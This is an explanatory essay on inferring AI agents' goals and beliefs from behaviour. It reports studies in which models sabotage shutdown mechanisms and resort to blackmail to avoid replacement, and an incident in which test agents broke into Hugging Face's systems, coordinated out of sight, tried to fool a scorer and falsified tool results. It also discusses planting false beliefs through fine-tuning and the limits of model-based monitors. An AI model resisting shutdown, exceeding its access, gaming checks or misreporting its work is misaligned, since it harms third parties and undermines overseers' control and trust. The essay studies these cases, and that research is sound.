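Ward and colleagues apply their definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, agents trained on those levels still ran to the end, even with the coin directly in front of them, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for their behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin. A complete test would check every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible.

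Two explanations fit the first agent's behavior. The usual one is that it learned the wrong goal. The other is that it wanted whatever earned it rewards in training and wrongly believed that reaching the end earned them. Training with coins in many places would correct either mistake equally well. The experiment shows that the agent wasn't trying to reach the coin, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether an agent of this kind has beliefs at all.

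In the tests on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, the interventions are changes to the prompt. In one test, a user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. Under the behavioural definition, this change is evidence that GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get the user medical help.

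In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked for breakfast ideas, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple, which served as a control. The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had done so. Getting the user to say "monkey" was a subgoal that depended on a causal belief, which the researchers had supplied in the prompt.

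The test gave the wrong result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, and named it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would know how to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle, in which case the added sentence changed its beliefs. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention changed its priorities, making it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In both cases, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A useful control would be a prompt in which the user names the explosive but says they do *not*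 know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the name rather than the guarantee would explain the change.

These demonstrations use only a handful of exchanges. Ward and colleagues count any difference in meaning as a change of policy, although they note that a model's replies can depend on small details of the prompt. Measuring how often the behaviour changes takes many repetitions, which later experiments on shutdown include.

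### Learning beliefs from preferences

An observer who can offer an agent many choices can separate its beliefs from its values. Halpern and Piermont consider an agent that ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the leaves are yellow, water the plant; otherwise do nothing".

They infer causal beliefs from indifference. Suppose the plant-care robot is certain that its plant needs moist soil. It can either have the plant watered, or have it watered and also have the soil made moist by some other means, at no extra cost. If it is indifferent,

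do(water) ~ do(water, soil = moist),

then it believes that watering makes the soil moist, since the extra step would add nothing. If it prefers the second option, it thinks that watering alone may leave the soil dry. By asking about many combinations of variables, the observer can work out which ones the robot thinks affect which others. One of the axioms rules out circles of causes.

An agent may also be indifferent because it doesn't care about the outcome. The robot has no preference between a wet floor and a dry one, so an observer can't tell from its choices whether it thinks watering wets the floor. If the plant would thrive anyway, the observer can't tell what the robot believes about the soil either. Halpern and Piermont prove that preferences determine a single causal model, for the situations the agent considers possible, exactly when there is always just one value of each remaining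 variable that would leave the agent indifferent. This limitation matters little when looking for subgoals, because an agent cannot have a subgoal that makes no difference to anything it values. It matters more when trying to learn which side effects the agent foresees.

An observer can also use the framework to tell the mistaken robot from the plant-killing one. When an intervention sets *every* variable, the agent's causal beliefs don't affect the outcome it expects, so its ranking of such interventions depends only on its values. The mistaken robot prefers moist soil with a healthy plant to moist soil with a dead one, and the plant-killing robot prefers the reverse. Once the observer knows the agent's values, they can infer its causal beliefs from its choices between interventions that set only some of the variables.

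Bets are another source of evidence. The economics paper *Causality* (2018) distinguishes what an agent would bet after *observing* an event from what it would bet after a controlled intervention. In the example of the garden sprinkler that is on 30% of the time, a ticket pays $1 if the sprinkler was on. Someone who sees green grass should pay up to 59 cents for the ticket, but only up to 30 cents if the grass is green because somebody painted it. A person who would pay 59 cents in both cases has treated the painted grass as evidence that the sprinkler was on.

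The number of possible interventions grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten variables that can each take two values, an observer can set each one to either value or leave it alone, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 interventions before counting conditional ones. Asking a language model what it would prefer is quicker, but its answer may not match what it would do. One of Halpern and Piermont's axioms also requires the agent to be certain of the equations in its model, though it can be unsure about outside factors such as the kind of plant.

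### Why do some models resist being switched off?

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. In its test, a model solves maths problems and learns partway through that asking for the next one will trigger a shutdown. Even when the instructions warned o3 about the shutdown and told it to comply, it sometimes prevented it. Staying on could have been a terminal goal for o3 or a subgoal of finishing the problems, or o3 could have misunderstood what the user wanted.

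Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates these possibilities in the same environment. The team read the reasoning of Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro and then changed the instructions. When the prompt clearly prioritized allowing the shutdown over the task, Gemini, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, stopped resisting. The models also complied perfectly when the prompt called for a shutdown only after the task was complete.

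Stating the priority changes what the model is supposed to care about most, but a shutdown would still end the task early. The result of this change would also fit a model that had a weak wish to survive and a stronger one to obey. Postponing the shutdown is closer to Ward and colleagues' test, because it guarantees that the model can finish its task first. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist, so the models' compliance suggests that staying on was mainly a subgoal of finishing the problems.

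Misunderstanding also contributed to the resistance. In the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a commenter finds the resistance strange because the original instructions were not very ambiguous. The commenter argues that a person told to let a visitor take their pen during a quiz would not normally hide it. A member of the team replies that an escape room is a closer comparison, since a player told that taking the key will end the game may suspect a trick. The team member adds that Gemini often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle, and raised the possibility that dealing with it was the real test.

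The commenters also disagree about how much the result matters. One of the investigators distinguishes "narrow" self-preservation, where a model resists shutdown in order to finish its current task, from a "general" tendency to resist across tasks. He thinks the narrow kind explains everything in this environment, and that developers can manage it by telling a model which constraints come first. A critic replies that even a model with no general drive will resist shutdown in session after session, whatever its task, if it works out each time that staying on would help. The critic also doubts that developers could list every unwelcome subgoal in a prompt.

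Under the belief-based definition, the narrow kind is an ordinary subgoal, like the coffee robot's resistance to being switched off. The critic is right that a model could have the same reason to resist in many tasks, and an experiment in one environment cannot show how many.

A larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task, and the rates differed greatly between models. Clearer and stronger instructions affected these rates, as in the DeepMind experiments. But the models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Uncertainty about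 priorities does not easily explain this, because developers generally want models to give the system prompt more weight.

The results of an experiment by the AI company Anthropic are hard to interpret. Models learned that a newer model with the same goals would replace them. Most still resorted to blackmail to prevent this, even though they had no explicit goal and no clear conflict with the company beyond the threat of replacement. An agent that cared only about results should not mind being replaced by a better one with the same aims. However, some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about the new model's aims, and an agent that doubts this claim has a reason to resist. Others immediately stated that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, from faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or from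 suspicion of the scenario.

### Changing a belief through training

Researchers can train a model to believe a falsehood, rather than stating it in a prompt. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they generate many documents that treat a false claim as true and continue the model's training on them. For *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers studied what makes this work by having the language model Claude revise particular features of the documents and comparing the effects.

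The model's belief in the false claim depended most on whether the documents agreed with one another and directly reinforced the claim. The documents' realism and the apparent credibility of their source mattered much less. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, particularly one that used highly technical descriptions. If models acquire causal beliefs from ordinary text in the same way, they could come to believe a mistaken claim that many documents repeat, even if none of the documents looks authoritative.

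Researchers could test for a subgoal directly by changing the belief it depends on. Suppose a language model controls the plant-care robot, and researchers train it to believe that moist soil rots roots. If the robot then stops watering, moist soil was probably a subgoal of keeping the plant healthy. The training documents would have to describe the effect on roots without saying that good gardeners avoid watering, because that might teach the new behaviour directly. Researchers could also train a second copy on an unrelated falsehood to check whether the extra training alone changes the robot's behaviour.

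A robot that kept watering would be harder to interpret. It might want moist soil for its own sake, or the training might have taught it to repeat a sentence about roots without changing what it expects to happen. The researchers would first have to check whether its belief had changed another way, for example by asking the model to diagnose an overwatered plant.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

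In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines why. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret "flag". Some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

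Somebody who saw only the break-in might have guessed that the agents wanted to steal data or damage the company. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to know how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. AI systems working for the investigators tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
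|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the primary motive for roughly 60 of them, and solutions or records were the primary motive for roughly 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

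Fooling the scorer became a subgoal largely because of a false belief. The agents had already found a shortcut that gave them the correct flags. But after reading the paper about ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

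One coordinating agent also hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to attack. It sent other agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the break-in. It looks like the subgoal of breaking in disappeared along with the belief behind it, but the coordinating agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

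Many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them. They hoped to find something useful, and some noted that they had plenty of compute left. Like the robot that waters a plant when there is only a 10% chance that moist soil will be needed, an agent can have a subgoal based on a weak belief if acting on it seems to take few resources. The agents gave little weight to the harm to Hugging Face. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them.

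The transcripts also contain mistakes in causal reasoning. The agents' environments sometimes crashed and restarted, and some agents blamed a lack of memory until they saw restarts without heavy memory use. After two large waves of restarts, one agent inferred from the gap between them that waves came at regular intervals, and it persuaded others to speed up their plans. No wave came at the predicted time. False causal beliefs changed what agents did in these cases, but the cases don't show how often language models make such errors.

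### Written reasoning as evidence

METR could hardly have discovered what the agents believed about the scorer without their written reasoning. The agents were also candid in many places. Agents wrote that they were exceeding their instructions, and one continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

Some evidence suggests that the agents did not write their reasoning for show. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified results from software tools. Yet the agents seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggests that the agents may not have learned to worry about scorers reading their reasoning because OpenAI tries not to train models on it. The investigators were not sure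 of this explanation.

A stated reason may still be incomplete, or may play no part in the choice. GPT-4 wrote out its plan about the monkey because its instructions asked for "internal reasoning", so the written steps may not have determined its next message. The DeepMind team treated Gemini's reasoning as a hypothesis to test. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about priorities, so the team changed the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed.

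The absence of a reason from an agent's transcript is weaker evidence than its presence. METR's scans found that the agents often wrote about evading automatic security checks but only very rarely about hiding from people. The transcripts were so long, often millions of words or word fragments each, that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it once described an agent's change to some software without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.
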